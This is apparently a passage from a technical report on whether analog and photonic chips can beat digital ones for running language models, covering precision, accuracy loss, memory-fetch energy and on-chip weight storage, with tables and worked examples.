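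Chen and colleagues count 328 million operations per image, more than 99% of them in the optics, because multiplying 160,000 inputs by a grid of 160,000 by 1,024 weights would take that many. But the two plates have only 320,000 adjustable points in total, about one for every 500 weights in that grid, and the points can't be changed after etching. The programmable part is the 1,024 by 3 grid of weights in the electronics, which accounts for 6,144 operations per image. Counting only those operations gives an efficiency of 1.4 TOPS/W with one-bit weights.

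Chen and colleagues give a more cautious count based on LeNet, a small digital network that needs 21.7 million operations to reach the same accuracy. That count would put ACCEL at 4,950 TOPS/W. They also measured an Nvidia A100 graphics processor on the same task at 18.5 millijoules per image, about 4 million times as much as ACCEL. But processing one small image at a time leaves most of an A100 idle. At peak efficiency, it would need about 9 microjoules for LeNet's operations.

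ACCEL still has a large advantage at its own task. Even a 28 nm digital macro at 27.4 TOPS/W would need about 0.8 microjoules for LeNet's arithmetic, some 180 times ACCEL's energy, and the digital system would also need a camera. A fixed optical filter is very efficient when the input is already light and the filter never has to change. A language model needs billions of rewritable weights, so ACCEL's 74,800 TOPS/W does not indicate how efficiently a photonic chip would run one.

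Impressive speed figures can also be projections from a single channel. Morison and colleagues describe a photonic design by Pappas and colleagues with a projected speed of 262 TOPS. This assumes that all the paths of a 16 by 16 system work at once, but the experiment used one weight modulator and one input modulator, switched from path to path. The measured precision at that speed was 1.7 effective bits.

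Surveys then repeat figures like these. *What is next for LLMs?* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the most advanced photonic systems have already surpassed electronic ones by orders of magnitude in energy efficiency and density. Its table gives efficiencies for five photonic systems without adjusting for precision or for what each figure includes. Three of the five achieve 0.4, 1.27 and 2.9 TOPS/W, compared with 2.3 for the first TPU. The claim about energy efficiency therefore depends on the other two, ACCEL and a laboratory system of small lasers at 142.9 TOPS/W. The electronic baselines are also low, at 0.63 TOPS/W for an Nvidia graphics processor and 0.20 for a Google TPU.

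## Are analog and photonic chips precise enough for current AI models?

The best analog arrays at 28 nm do several times as many operations per joule as digital ones, but their results are approximate. A model that runs on them may give worse answers, and most ways of restoring its accuracy use up some of the energy saved.

### What one more bit costs

An 8-bit digital multiplier forms 64 one-bit products and adds them up. A 9-bit multiplier forms 81, so it takes roughly 27% more area and energy.

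In an analog circuit limited by thermal noise, each additional bit of precision takes four times the energy, as it does in a precise ADC. The square of the noise voltage on a capacitor is *kT/C*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *C* the capacitance, so halving the noise to gain one bit takes four times the capacitance.

Light follows a similar rule. The photon count in a beam averaging *N* photons fluctuates by about √*N*, so doubling the signal-to-noise ratio takes four times as many photons. If the noise comes mainly from the amplifier behind the detector, doubling the light is enough, because that noise doesn't grow with the beam.

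The fourfold rule applies only where noise is the limit, which for an ADC means above about 10 bits. The KU Leuven formula for 28 nm converters gives these energies, next to those of a digital multiplier:

| Energy relative to 8 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 10 bits | 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital multiplier | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| ADC | 0.46 | 0.70 | 1 | 2.4 | 21 |

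Going from 8 to 9 bits raises the energy of the analog-to-digital converter (ADC) by 34%, not much more than the increase for the digital multiplier. Going from 10 to 11 bits multiplies the ADC's energy by 2.6. In photonic chips, energy starts to rise steeply at much lower precision. In the lithium niobate designs by Morison and colleagues, adding a third bit multiplies the energy per operation by 1.6, and adding a sixth multiplies it by 3.2. Lightmatter acknowledges that the energy of photonic computation rises exponentially with precision, and sometimes faster.

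### Weights, activations and sums

A single figure such as "8-bit" does not distinguish between the precision of the activations, the weights and the sums. The DAC limits the precision of the activations, the memory cells limit that of the weights, and the ADC limits that of the sums. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) treat these as separate sources of error in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*.

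SRAM stores weights exactly, but the conductances of phase-change and resistive cells are slightly wrong from the start and drift afterwards. Karfakis and Gupta express this error in effective bits, the number of bits at which an exactly stored digital weight would have the same average rounding error. In their simulations, phase-change weights have 4.6 effective bits one second after programming and 4.3 a day later. Resistive weights fall from 5.2 to 4.1 over the same period.

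Analog and digital chips differ most in how precisely they compute sums. When a digital chip adds 512 products of unsigned 4-bit numbers, the total can reach 512 × 15 × 15, or 115,200, and a 17-bit running sum stores it exactly. An analog chip with a 9-bit ADC divides the same range into 512 steps, each 225 wide, and rounds away any smaller differences. Typical sums also span only about 1/√512, or 1/23, of the range, so about four and a half of the ADC's nine bits go unused.

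### What a 9-bit converter does to a language model

*IMC-CLINIC* simulates language models on the capacitor-based SRAM macro behind the 128 TOPS/W figure. The simulated array has 512 rows and 9-bit ADCs. It splits each 8-bit weight and activation into two 4-bit halves, so each 8-bit multiplication takes four 4-bit ones.

The method it proposes, clipping, caps the largest weights and activations so that the rest can use the available range better. Capping both at 60% of their maximum shrinks each ADC step to 36% (0.6 × 0.6) of its former value. Capping also introduces errors in the largest values, so the method uses a formula to find the caps with the smallest total error. Grid search, an older method, tries many caps and takes at least ten times as long.

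The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 36%:

| Model | Digital, 8-bit | Analog, no clipping | Analog, grid search | Analog, *IMC-CLINIC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 38.4% | 48.8% | 57.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71.4% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.8% | 35.9% | 41.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5% | 44.2% | 58.2% | 64.7% |

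The new method scores 6.5 to 11.5 percentage points higher than grid search but 4.8 to 13.4 points lower than digital. Digital 8-bit arithmetic comes within 0.2 points of 16-bit floating point on all four models, so nearly all of the loss comes from the ADCs. The simulation somewhat overstates analog accuracy because it leaves out circuit noise. Adding random noise of a fifth of an ADC step lowers LLaMA-3.2-3B's score from 57.5% to 52.7%.

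Analog chips get their energy advantage from large arrays, but accuracy falls as arrays grow, so a designer can't assume that an array with 1,024 rows will be both as efficient as its size allows and as accurate as a small one. With the same 9-bit ADCs, LLaMA-3.2-3B scores 62.6% on arrays with 128 rows, 49.7% with 1,024 and 42.4% with 2,048.

### Models that tolerate errors

Another approach is to change the model. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) trained existing language models further while simulating the noise and rounding of analog hardware, so that the models learned to tolerate both. This took billions of tokens (pieces of text) and access to suitable data.

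Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining. They subtract each input's average, which digital logic adds back later, and then spread large values over several channels using a fixed mixing called a Hadamard rotation. For example, the rotation turns four outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0 into −4, 4, 4 and 4. This halves the largest value, so the ADC can use steps half as wide. Digital logic then reverses the mixing. The extra work is less than 1% of all operations.

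Karfakis and Gupta reproduced the settings of the IBM study, including its phase-change noise, 8-bit inputs and 8-bit outputs. The scores are averages over four multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Digital, 16-bit | Analog, unmodified | Analog, retrained | Analog, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 82.1% | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.2% | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

After retraining, the larger model still loses 2.4 points and the smaller one 4.7. Karfakis and Gupta also found that bigger models lose less. On simulated resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs, rotation raised the score of the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 from 27.0% to 72.2%, compared with 74.4% in floating point.

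Measurements on real chips cover much smaller models. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (2025), IBM ran a language model with 7.1 million distinct weights on phase-change memory. Its average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8% below the floating-point reference. The result shows that the approach works in hardware, but LLaMA-3.1-8B has more than a thousand times as many weights.

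Multiple-choice tests may also understate the damage from noise. When a model writes an answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so one wrong token can cause errors in the rest, as *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) points out. If noise had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each token, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one change, though many changes would be harmless.

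Analog noise badly degrades mathematical reasoning. Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems solved step by step. With simulated weight noise of 3%, the model solved 38.0% of them. Training a small set of extra digital weights to compensate raised this to 70.7%, but similar training on a digital chip gave 85.1%. The simulation left out converter errors. It also used less than half the noise they considered typical of phase-change memory, because at the full 6.7% the answers were often too close to random for the training to work.

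Using digital circuits for the most sensitive work can avoid some of the loss. Rahman and Qian, in *Attention Under Attack*, found that noise does the most harm in the layers that prepare a transformer's attention step, where the model weighs earlier words against one another. Tan, Isoaho and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference*, simulated a chip that switches between analog and digital as it runs. Compared with 16-bit digital arithmetic, it used an estimated 45% less computing resources but worsened perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by about 8%. Judging by the *IMC-CLINIC* results, an 8-bit digital chip would save at least as much with almost no loss.

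### A comparison at equal accuracy

The 128 TOPS/W macro is 3.5 to 4.7 times as efficient as the best measured digital macros at 28 nm. But the digital macros run an 8-bit model without loss, while LLaMA-3.2-3B loses 7.5 points on the simulated analog array. The *IMC-CLINIC* results make it possible to estimate what closing that gap would take.

The model scores 23.4 points below 16-bit floating point with 8-bit ADCs, 7.5 points below with 9-bit ADCs and 2.9 points below with 10-bit ADCs. An eleventh bit would probably bring it to within about 1 point, but *IMC-CLINIC* stops at 10 bits because energy and sensitivity to noise rise sharply after that. According to the KU Leuven formula, an 11-bit conversion takes 4.6 times the energy of a 9-bit one.

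Suppose that the ADCs account for 60% of the macro's energy, the highest share that Kavishwar and Shanbhag report for leading analog chips. The macro's total energy then rises by a factor of 0.4 + 0.6 × 4.6, or about 3.1:

| ADC | Loss of accuracy | Macro efficiency | Lead over digital macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 bits | 7.5 points | 128 TOPS/W | 3.5 to 4.7 times |
| 10 bits | 2.9 points | 88 TOPS/W | 2.4 to 3.2 times |
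| 11 bits | about 1 point (extrapolated) | 41 TOPS/W | 1.1 to 1.5 times |

If the ADCs take only 30% of the energy, the 11-bit macro achieves 62 TOPS/W and leads by 1.7 to 2.3 times.

These estimates may underrate analog chips. *IMC-CLINIC* assumes that the ADC covers the largest possible sum, whereas Karfakis and Gupta fit its range to the sums that actually occur, which is how they manage with 4 to 6 bits. A narrower range reduces the number of comparisons the ADC makes, but its voltage steps are no larger, so the circuit's noise must be just as low. Retraining could also recover some accuracy without increasing the energy per operation. Even so, much of the best analog macro's lead comes from accepting less accurate results.

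### Lightmatter's shared scale factors

Photonic chips have an additional difficulty, because the values in a network vary enormously while the brightness of a beam covers a limited range. Lightmatter's answer is adaptive block floating point, in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor. Take the inputs 12, 3 and −6 and the weights 0.02, −0.04 and 0.01:

1. The electronics find the largest absolute value in each block, 12 for the inputs and 0.04 for the weights.
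2. They divide each block by that value, which gives inputs of 1, 0.25 and −0.5 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and round the results to the converters' precision.
3. The analog hardware multiplies and adds, which gives 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.
4. An amplifier enlarges this sum before the ADC reads it. Suppose that a 4-bit ADC covers −4 to 4 in steps of 0.5. It would read 0.125 as 0, but with fourfold amplification it reads 0.5.
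5. Digital logic divides by 4 and multiplies by both scale factors, 12 and 0.04, to get 0.06, which is the right answer.

The amplification pushes any sum beyond ±1 outside the ADC's range. *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware* (2022) describes the tradeoff as gaining one low-order bit and losing one high-order bit each time the signal doubles. This works because most sums are small, but it also amplifies any noise already in the signal.

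According to Liu and colleagues, the image-recognition network ResNet-18 kept 97.8% of its 32-bit accuracy on CIFAR-10 when run on Lightmatter's processor without retraining. If the digital network misclassified 5% of the images, the photonic one would misclassify about 7%. This is a good result for an analog processor, but CIFAR-10 has only ten categories and ResNet-18 is small by current standards.

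### Buying precision back with extra passes

A chip that is accurate only for small numbers can still multiply large ones by splitting them into slices. In decimal, 47 × 36 takes four one-digit multiplications:

4×3×100 + 4×6×10 + 7×3×10 + 7×6 = 1,692

The analog part does the small multiplications, and digital logic shifts and adds the results. Splitting both numbers into *s* slices takes *s*² products:

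| Number format | Significant bits | 4-bit slices | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 16-bit floating point | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| 32-bit floating point | 24 | 6 | 36 |

In a noise-limited analog circuit, each extra bit of precision takes four times the signal energy, so going from 4 to 8 bits in one step would take 4⁴, or 256, times as much. Slicing takes only four times as much. But its energy use grows with the square of the number of bits, as in a digital multiplier, so slicing gives analog no advantage at high precision.

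For *LightMat-HP*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a photonic multiplier from laboratory components and measured its errors. Relative to the largest possible product, the average error was about the same for 3-bit numbers (0.61 out of 49, or 1.2%) as for 7-bit numbers (172 out of 16,129, or 1.1%). Slicing numbers into smaller pieces therefore helps only if the electronics can round each small product to the correct whole number, because an error in the product of two high 4-bit slices is multiplied by 256 in the result. The average error of 0.61 is slightly too large for this, since correct rounding requires an error below 0.5.

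Gong and colleagues nevertheless report errors below 1% for sums of many products, where random errors partly cancel. But their system, LightMat-HP, adds the small products digitally, so it loses much of the benefit of analog addition. If each product needs its own conversion, an 8-bit ADC at the 3.8 picojoules assumed for photonic chips uses far more energy than a complete 8-bit digital MAC. In simulations, LightMat-HP was more efficient than CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs, especially on small and medium-sized matrices, but the comparison didn't include a dedicated digital accelerator.

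Iterative correction suits chips that solve equations, such as the resistive-memory solver that Peking University presented in 2025. Suppose an analog solver's results are always 8% too low. For 4*x* = 10, it returns 2.3 instead of 2.5. An exact multiplication gives 4 × 2.3 = 9.2, which is 0.8 too low. The solver then solves 4*x* = 0.8 and returns 0.184, which brings the total to 2.484. A third pass brings it to 2.499. Each pass adds about 3.6 bits of precision, so reaching 24 bits takes seven passes, with an accurate multiplication between passes.

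If the chip does those multiplications at 24 bits using 4-bit slices, each one takes 36 products. The method is worthwhile for equations because solving them takes much more work than checking the answer. It doesn't help a chip run a neural network, because that work consists entirely of the accurate multiplication that the method uses for checking.

### Training is harder than inference

Each training step runs the network forwards, works backwards to calculate how each weight contributed to the error in its output, and then changes the weights slightly. Li, Wu and Chen (2026) note in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* that analog hardware introduces errors at all three stages.

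The last stage is especially difficult because the changes are tiny. If a memory cell has 16 levels between −1 and 1, the levels are 0.125 apart. A change of 0.0001 is lost unless another memory adds up about 1,250 such changes before the chip rewrites the cell. Li, Wu and Chen accumulate small changes this way, and they train only a small added set of weights while keeping the original weights fixed. Their method improved the fine-tuning of models with 1 and 8 billion weights under simulated noise, but fine-tuning is a much smaller job than training a model from scratch.

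Gong and colleagues consider the 4 to 8 bits of precision in most photonic accelerators insufficient for training. Digital chips can train with few bits in parts of the calculation, as Nvidia's H100 does with 8-bit floating point, because they can keep sums and stored weights at higher precision. An analog chip would need additional digital circuits and memory to keep its sums and weights at that precision.

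Noise-tolerant models still need digital hardware for training, because their developers simulate the analog errors on digital processors. Li, Ferro and colleagues used a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory even to train the small sets of weights they added. A country that built only analog inference chips would still have to train or adapt its models on other hardware.

### Do 4-bit models favour analog?

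Advocates reply that precision matters less than it used to. Lightmatter points out that AI has moved from 32-bit numbers to as few as 4 bits, which makes it possible to run models on photonic hardware. A chip with 4-bit weights would have been of little use for such work 20 years ago. But digital chips also save energy when they use fewer bits.

The KU Leuven model shows how the savings compare for arrays with 1,024 inputs:

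| Femtojoules per MAC | Analog | Digital | Digital ÷ analog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights and activations | 38 | 264 | 7 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 9 | 73 | 8 |

Analog's relative lead over digital grows slightly because analog has a quarter as many slices to convert, while the digital adder tree still has to carry wide sums. But the energy analog saves per MAC falls from about 0.23 to 0.06 picojoules, so there is less to gain from replacing the digital array. The ADCs also need as many bits as before, because each conversion still digitizes the sum of 1,024 products.

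Arrays that store a whole weight in one phase-change or resistive cell gain less from lower-precision weights, because a 4-bit weight takes one cell and one conversion, the same as an 8-bit weight. Since these cells hold only about 4 effective bits after a day, the fair comparison is with digital hardware that uses 4-bit weights. Büchel and colleagues made that comparison and reported similar accuracy. They also found that their noise-tolerant models can run on low-precision digital chips, so digital hardware can benefit from the retraining too.

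Photonic chips benefit most from lower precision. Going from 6 to 4 effective bits makes the best lithium niobate design 5.8 times as efficient, and a digital multiplier about 2.3 times as efficient. But the projected photonic efficiency at 2 bits, 3.9 TOPS/W, is still only a ninth of what a digital in-memory design achieves with 4-bit numbers at 28 nm.

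## Does the advantage survive when a whole model runs, memory included?

Macro efficiency figures apply when the weights are already in the array, but a chip running a language model must keep fetching them from external memory. Each fetch takes the same energy whether the chip then multiplies digitally, in analog or with light. The energy savings from a more efficient multiplier therefore depend on how many times the chip uses each weight before replacing it.

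### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Running a language model has two phases, as Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together. Each weight takes part in one MAC per token, so for a 4,000-token prompt the chip uses each weight 4,000 times per load from memory.

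In decode, the model generates one token at a time and must finish each before starting the next, so it goes through all its weights again for every token. Patel and Singh point out that for a single user, the chip uses each weight only once before loading the next.

Serving several users in a batch increases the reuse of each weight, as it did on Google's first TPU. With a batch of ten, the chip uses each weight ten times per load.

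### The energy of fetching a weight

Sun and colleagues use 3.7 picojoules per bit for external memory in their model, so an 8-bit weight takes 29.6 picojoules to fetch. A digital MAC at 28 nm takes between 0.06 picojoules, in the best in-memory macros, and 0.4, in a conventional multiplier. If the chip uses each weight *R* times per load, then in picojoules:

energy per MAC = 29.6/*R* + energy of the multiplication and addition

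The KU Leuven model gives 0.264 picojoules for a MAC in a digital array with 1,024 inputs and 0.038 in an analog one. Adding the memory gives these totals:

| Uses per load | Memory (pJ per MAC) | Digital total | Analog total | Saved by analog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2.96 | 3.22 | 3.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 77% |

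When decoding for a single user, an array that is seven times as efficient saves less than 1% of the total energy. Fetching a weight from memory takes about as much energy as 110 multiplications, so the multiplier's energy use matters more than the memory's only when each weight is used more than about 110 times per load.

Analog needs even more reuse when the best measured macros are compared. A digital macro at 36.5 TOPS/W takes 0.055 picojoules per MAC, and the 128 TOPS/W analog macro takes 0.016. At 100 uses per load, the analog macro cuts total energy, including memory loads, by only 11%.

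Prefill suits analog much better. With a 4,000-token prompt, analog's lead in the model shrinks only from sevenfold to sixfold, provided the chip can hold the intermediate results for all those tokens.

### What current memories use

Published energy figures for current memories vary about tenfold, partly because they cover different parts of the data path. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which leading AI chips use, stacks memory dies next to the processor. Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack of the newest generation, HBM4, uses roughly 40 W to deliver 1,638 gigabytes a second, which works out at 3.1 picojoules per bit. For the previous generation, HBM3E, *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 picojoules per bit and *LLMET* (2026) uses 5.74.

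Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, also count the energy the processor uses to receive the data. For Nvidia's A100, that adds 8.5 picojoules per bit to the memory's 4.6.

| Memory | pJ per bit | pJ per 8-bit weight | Uses per load to match a 0.264 pJ MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4, Ma and Patterson | 3.1 | 24 | 93 |
| HBM3E, *RPU* | 3.4 | 28 | 104 |
| HBM3E, *LLMET* | 5.7 | 46 | 174 |
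| HBM on the A100, whole path | 13.1 | 105 | 400 |
| GDDR7 on a circuit board, whole path | 18.5 | 148 | 560 |
| DDR5 module, Ma and Patterson | 29 | 235 | 890 |

The 3.7 picojoules in the example are therefore close to the best that current memory achieves. HBM also needs advanced packaging to connect it to the processor. A designer without access to that packaging would use memory on the circuit board, and a better multiplier would then matter even less.

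The connection to memory takes up area as well as energy. In the 7 nm robot-control chip modelled in *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models*, reading external memory takes 51% of the energy, even with two- to four-bit weights. The memory interface covers 14.4 mm² of the die, compared with 4.6 mm² for the accelerator.

### How far larger batches help

A data centre with many users can run batches of 100 or more, but larger batches don't reduce all of the memory traffic per token. For each earlier token in a conversation, the chip stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in the KV cache. Each user has a separate cache, and the chip reads all of it every time it produces a token for that user.

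For a 4,096-token conversation with LLaMA-3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, Patel and Singh put the cache at 537 MB in 16-bit numbers. Storing it in 8-bit numbers halves that, and reading it then takes 7.9 millijoules per token at 3.7 picojoules per bit. Loading the weights takes 237 millijoules, which the whole batch shares:

| Batch | Weights (mJ per token) | KV cache | Digital MACs | Analog MACs | Saved by analog |
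|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 23.7 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 18% |

Even with a very large batch, the analog array saves less than a fifth of the energy. In a conversation of 128,000 tokens, reading the cache takes about 250 millijoules per token, and the array saves less than 1% at any batch size. These estimates exclude the MACs of attention, which would add about an eighth to the computing at 4,096 tokens.

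Many large models also use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. If a model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 100 tokens uses each expert's weights only about three times, on average, each time they are loaded.

Faster arithmetic can still save energy by allowing larger batches. Karfakis and colleagues modelled DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model, on 144 graphics processors that had to give each user at least 15 tokens a second. Doubling the speed of matrix multiplication cut the energy per token by 31%, compared with 26% for doubling the memory bandwidth, because faster chips could handle larger batches within the time limit. But this gain comes from speed, and digital arrays at 28 nm are faster per unit area than analog ones.

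### Keeping every weight on the chip

A chip that holds the whole model doesn't have to fetch weights from external memory, so the energy its multipliers use matters again. But it is hard to fit all the weights on the chip. According to Ma and Patterson, the chip companies Cerebras and Groq both tried to use only on-chip SRAM, but language models outgrew it and both had to add external memory.

TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion weights, needs 550 MB at four bits per weight. Read-only memory (ROM) is the most compact way to store the weights on a 28 nm chip, because it needs only about one transistor per bit. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives densities at 28 nm of 1.31 MB per square millimetre for standard ROM and 2.46 MB for an analog version that stores four bits in each transistor.

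Rewritable analog memories are less dense. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists about 410,000 weights per square millimetre for a 40 nm flash chip and 66,000 for IBM's densest phase-change chip, made on a 14 nm process. The nearest 28 nm equivalent, the simulated design that uses trapped charge in ordinary transistors, would hold about 900,000 per square millimetre. The 64-channel photonic ring design holds 4,096 weights on about 25 mm², or 165 per square millimetre.

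| Storage | Process | 4-bit weights per mm² | 800 mm² dies for TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM, Peking University's digital macro | 28 nm | 260,000 | 5.3 |
| SRAM, Konno's analog-digital macro | 28 nm | 450,000 | 3.1 |
| Phase-change memory | 14 nm | 66,000 | 20 |
| Flash | 40 nm | 410,000 | 3.3 |
| Trapped charge (simulated) | 28 nm | 900,000 | 1.5 |
| Photonic rings | any | 165 | 8,300 |
| Standard ROM | 28 nm | 2.6 million | 0.5 |
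| Analog ROM, four bits per transistor | 28 nm | 4.9 million | 0.3 |

The standard ROM figure covers only storage. In the 7 nm chip that Guan and colleagues designed, ROM takes up 58% of the area, and the KV cache and arithmetic take up the rest. With the same proportions at 28 nm, TinyLlama would need about 720 mm², which just fits on one die.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes a 28 nm chip with TinyLlama built into its circuits, with an area of 520 mm². That is roughly the area of the storage cells alone. Adding Li's allowances of 40% for wiring and 15% for control brings the total to about 850 mm², so a model of this size is close to the limit of what one large die can hold.

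A ROM chip can save energy even if its array isn't especially efficient. In *BitROM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite 8.5 TOPS/W for the analog ROM with four bits per transistor, which makes it less efficient than most analog macros. At 0.24 picojoules per MAC, it still uses less than a hundredth of the energy of a digital chip that fetches every weight for a single user. But Zhang, Li and colleagues consider analog ROM too inaccurate for language models and chose digital arithmetic for their own design.

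Taalas has already built a digital chip with fixed weights, the HC1. It holds an 8-billion-weight model on one die made on a 6 nm process, according to *Ankhdjet* (2026). Making the chip for a new model requires changing only two of the masks that print its circuits. A 28 nm version would take several dies, because standard ROM is 3.3 times as dense at 7 nm as at 28 nm, and logic is more than six times as dense.

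Larger models are much harder to build into a chip. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that giving every weight of the 120-billion-weight GPT-OSS its own circuit would take 176,000 mm² and more than 200 sets of masks. Stored at four bits each in standard 28 nm ROM, the weights alone would fill about 57 dies, and each die would need its own masks.

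The most promising analog route is to bond a flash memory wafer to a logic chip. Narayanan and colleagues, from IBM and the memory maker Micron, built such a device and measured about 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, more than ten times the density of the 40 nm flash chip. At that density, TinyLlama would fit on about 220 mm². The weights are accurate to 3–4 bits.

The device's array achieves 4.2 TOPS/W, which is far below a digital in-memory macro but enough to beat any chip that fetches its weights for a single user. But its logic chip uses a 14 nm FinFET process. The converters and drivers need 5 mm², of which the flash cells cover only about 0.25 mm², so moving those circuits to 28 nm would probably lower the density considerably.

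### Attention has no fixed weights

Keeping the weights on the chip doesn't help with attention, which multiplies the current token's query, a list of numbers, by the key of every earlier token. With a query of (1, 2) and keys of (2, 1) and (0, 3), the scores are 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and 1×0 + 2×3 = 6. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, which the model uses to average the tokens' values. The keys and values depend on the conversation, so they can't be built into the chip at the factory.

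An analog array with SRAM can load new keys as easily as new weights. But during decode it uses them very few times per load, so it saves almost nothing compared with a digital array.

Rewriting is a much bigger problem for photonic chips. Jahannia and colleagues put the time to write a phase-change weight at 10 to 100 nanoseconds. A photonic array that took 100 nanoseconds to load a block of keys and 1 nanosecond to multiply them by a query would spend 99% of its time loading. At that rate, it would wear out in about ten seconds even if it could survive 100 million rewrites.

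Interferometer meshes have an additional delay because a processor must first convert the matrix into settings for the mesh. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) puts this delay at about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 by 12 matrix and concludes that such meshes are unsuitable for attention.

Some photonic designs avoid rewriting by putting both sets of numbers on fast modulators. The best known is Lightening-Transformer. *DxPTA* (Putra, Serunjogi and colleagues, 2026) searched for smaller chips based on it and found designs that run image models and BERT on up to 26 mm² and 4.8 W, in simulations at 4-bit precision. Electronics still handle storage, conversion and softmax. Because the optics don't store weights, every number must pass through a DAC and a modulator each time it enters them.

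### The part that stays digital

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If that part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the ROM chip by Guan and colleagues, the multiplications in attention take 34% of the time per token. If analog hardware made everything else seven times as fast, the whole chip would be 1 / (0.34 + 0.66/7) = 2.3 times as fast. If everything else took no time at all, the chip would be 2.9 times as fast. These estimates are optimistic, because the other 66% includes steps such as normalisation that analog arrays don't do. The same formula works for energy if the shares of time are replaced with shares of energy.

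Li's design is a more extreme case, because it runs attention on an ordinary laptop processor. For a 7-billion-weight model, the chip takes 64 microseconds per token, but the processor takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, which limits the system to 10 to 20 tokens a second. The chip draws about 1.1 W of the system's 7 to 12 W. Even a chip that used no time or energy would leave the speed almost unchanged and save at most 16% of the power.

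### Simulations of complete photonic systems

Zhu and colleagues simulated three photonic designs, including their converters, lasers and memory. Each design had eight 8 by 8 cores, 12 colours of light, 8-bit precision and a 5 GHz clock. The two test jobs, one with fixed weights and one from attention, had the same number of MACs.

Conversion between electronics and light, mainly in the DACs and modulators, used more energy than the lasers or data movement. The interferometer mesh couldn't run the attention job, and the ring design had large overheads for conversion, data movement and control.

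The third design, Lightening-Transformer, came out more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, a much newer chip than the A100. This is the strongest system-level result for photonics, but it probably assumes that most of the data is already on the chip. The fixed-weight job uses each weight only four times, so fetching the weights at 3.7 picojoules per bit would take 7.4 picojoules per MAC. That would limit any chip to 0.27 TOPS/W, about a ninth of the A100's peak efficiency.

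The simulation also doesn't show an advantage over a digital accelerator made on the same process as the photonic chip's electronics. Wide layers and large batches spread the energy used for conversion and fetching weights over more operations, so photonic chips have the best chance of an advantage when running large models for many simultaneous users. The KV cache would still limit the saving.

### Stacking memory on older logic

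Since most of the energy in decode goes to memory, shortening the path to memory saves more than improving the multiplier. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting the computing logic into the bottom die of an HBM stack would cut power by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth, which means about 1 to 1.5 picojoules per bit for HBM4. *RPU* instead models a stack with far less capacity than HBM3E that needs 1.45 picojoules per bit.

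Fetching an 8-bit weight from stacked memory takes 12 picojoules, at 1.5 picojoules per bit. With a batch of ten and leaving out the KV cache, a digital chip with stacked memory would use about 1.5 picojoules per MAC, of which 1.2 is for fetching weights and 0.26 is for computation. The analog chip with ordinary memory uses 3.0. An analog chip could also have stacked memory, but it would then use only 15% less energy than the digital one.

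Logic at 28 nm is fast enough for this work. One HBM4 stack delivers up to 2,048 gigabytes a second, and using each 8-bit weight ten times at that rate takes 41 TOPS, less than half the peak of Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip. A finer process, like analog computing, would save little energy because arithmetic uses only a small share of the total. If a 7 nm MAC uses a sixth of the energy of a 28 nm one, the switch saves about 7% of total energy at a batch of ten with ordinary memory.

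Heat escapes less easily from a stack, although Ma and Patterson suggest limiting it by running the logic slowly at a low voltage, which decode allows. Reading the memory cells also takes energy, however short the path. *Sangam* (2025) simulated LLaMA-2 7B on chips that combine memory dies with a logic die, and found that reading the memory took about 80% to 95% of the energy, while computing and communication took the rest.

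## How easily can each kind of chip be programmed?

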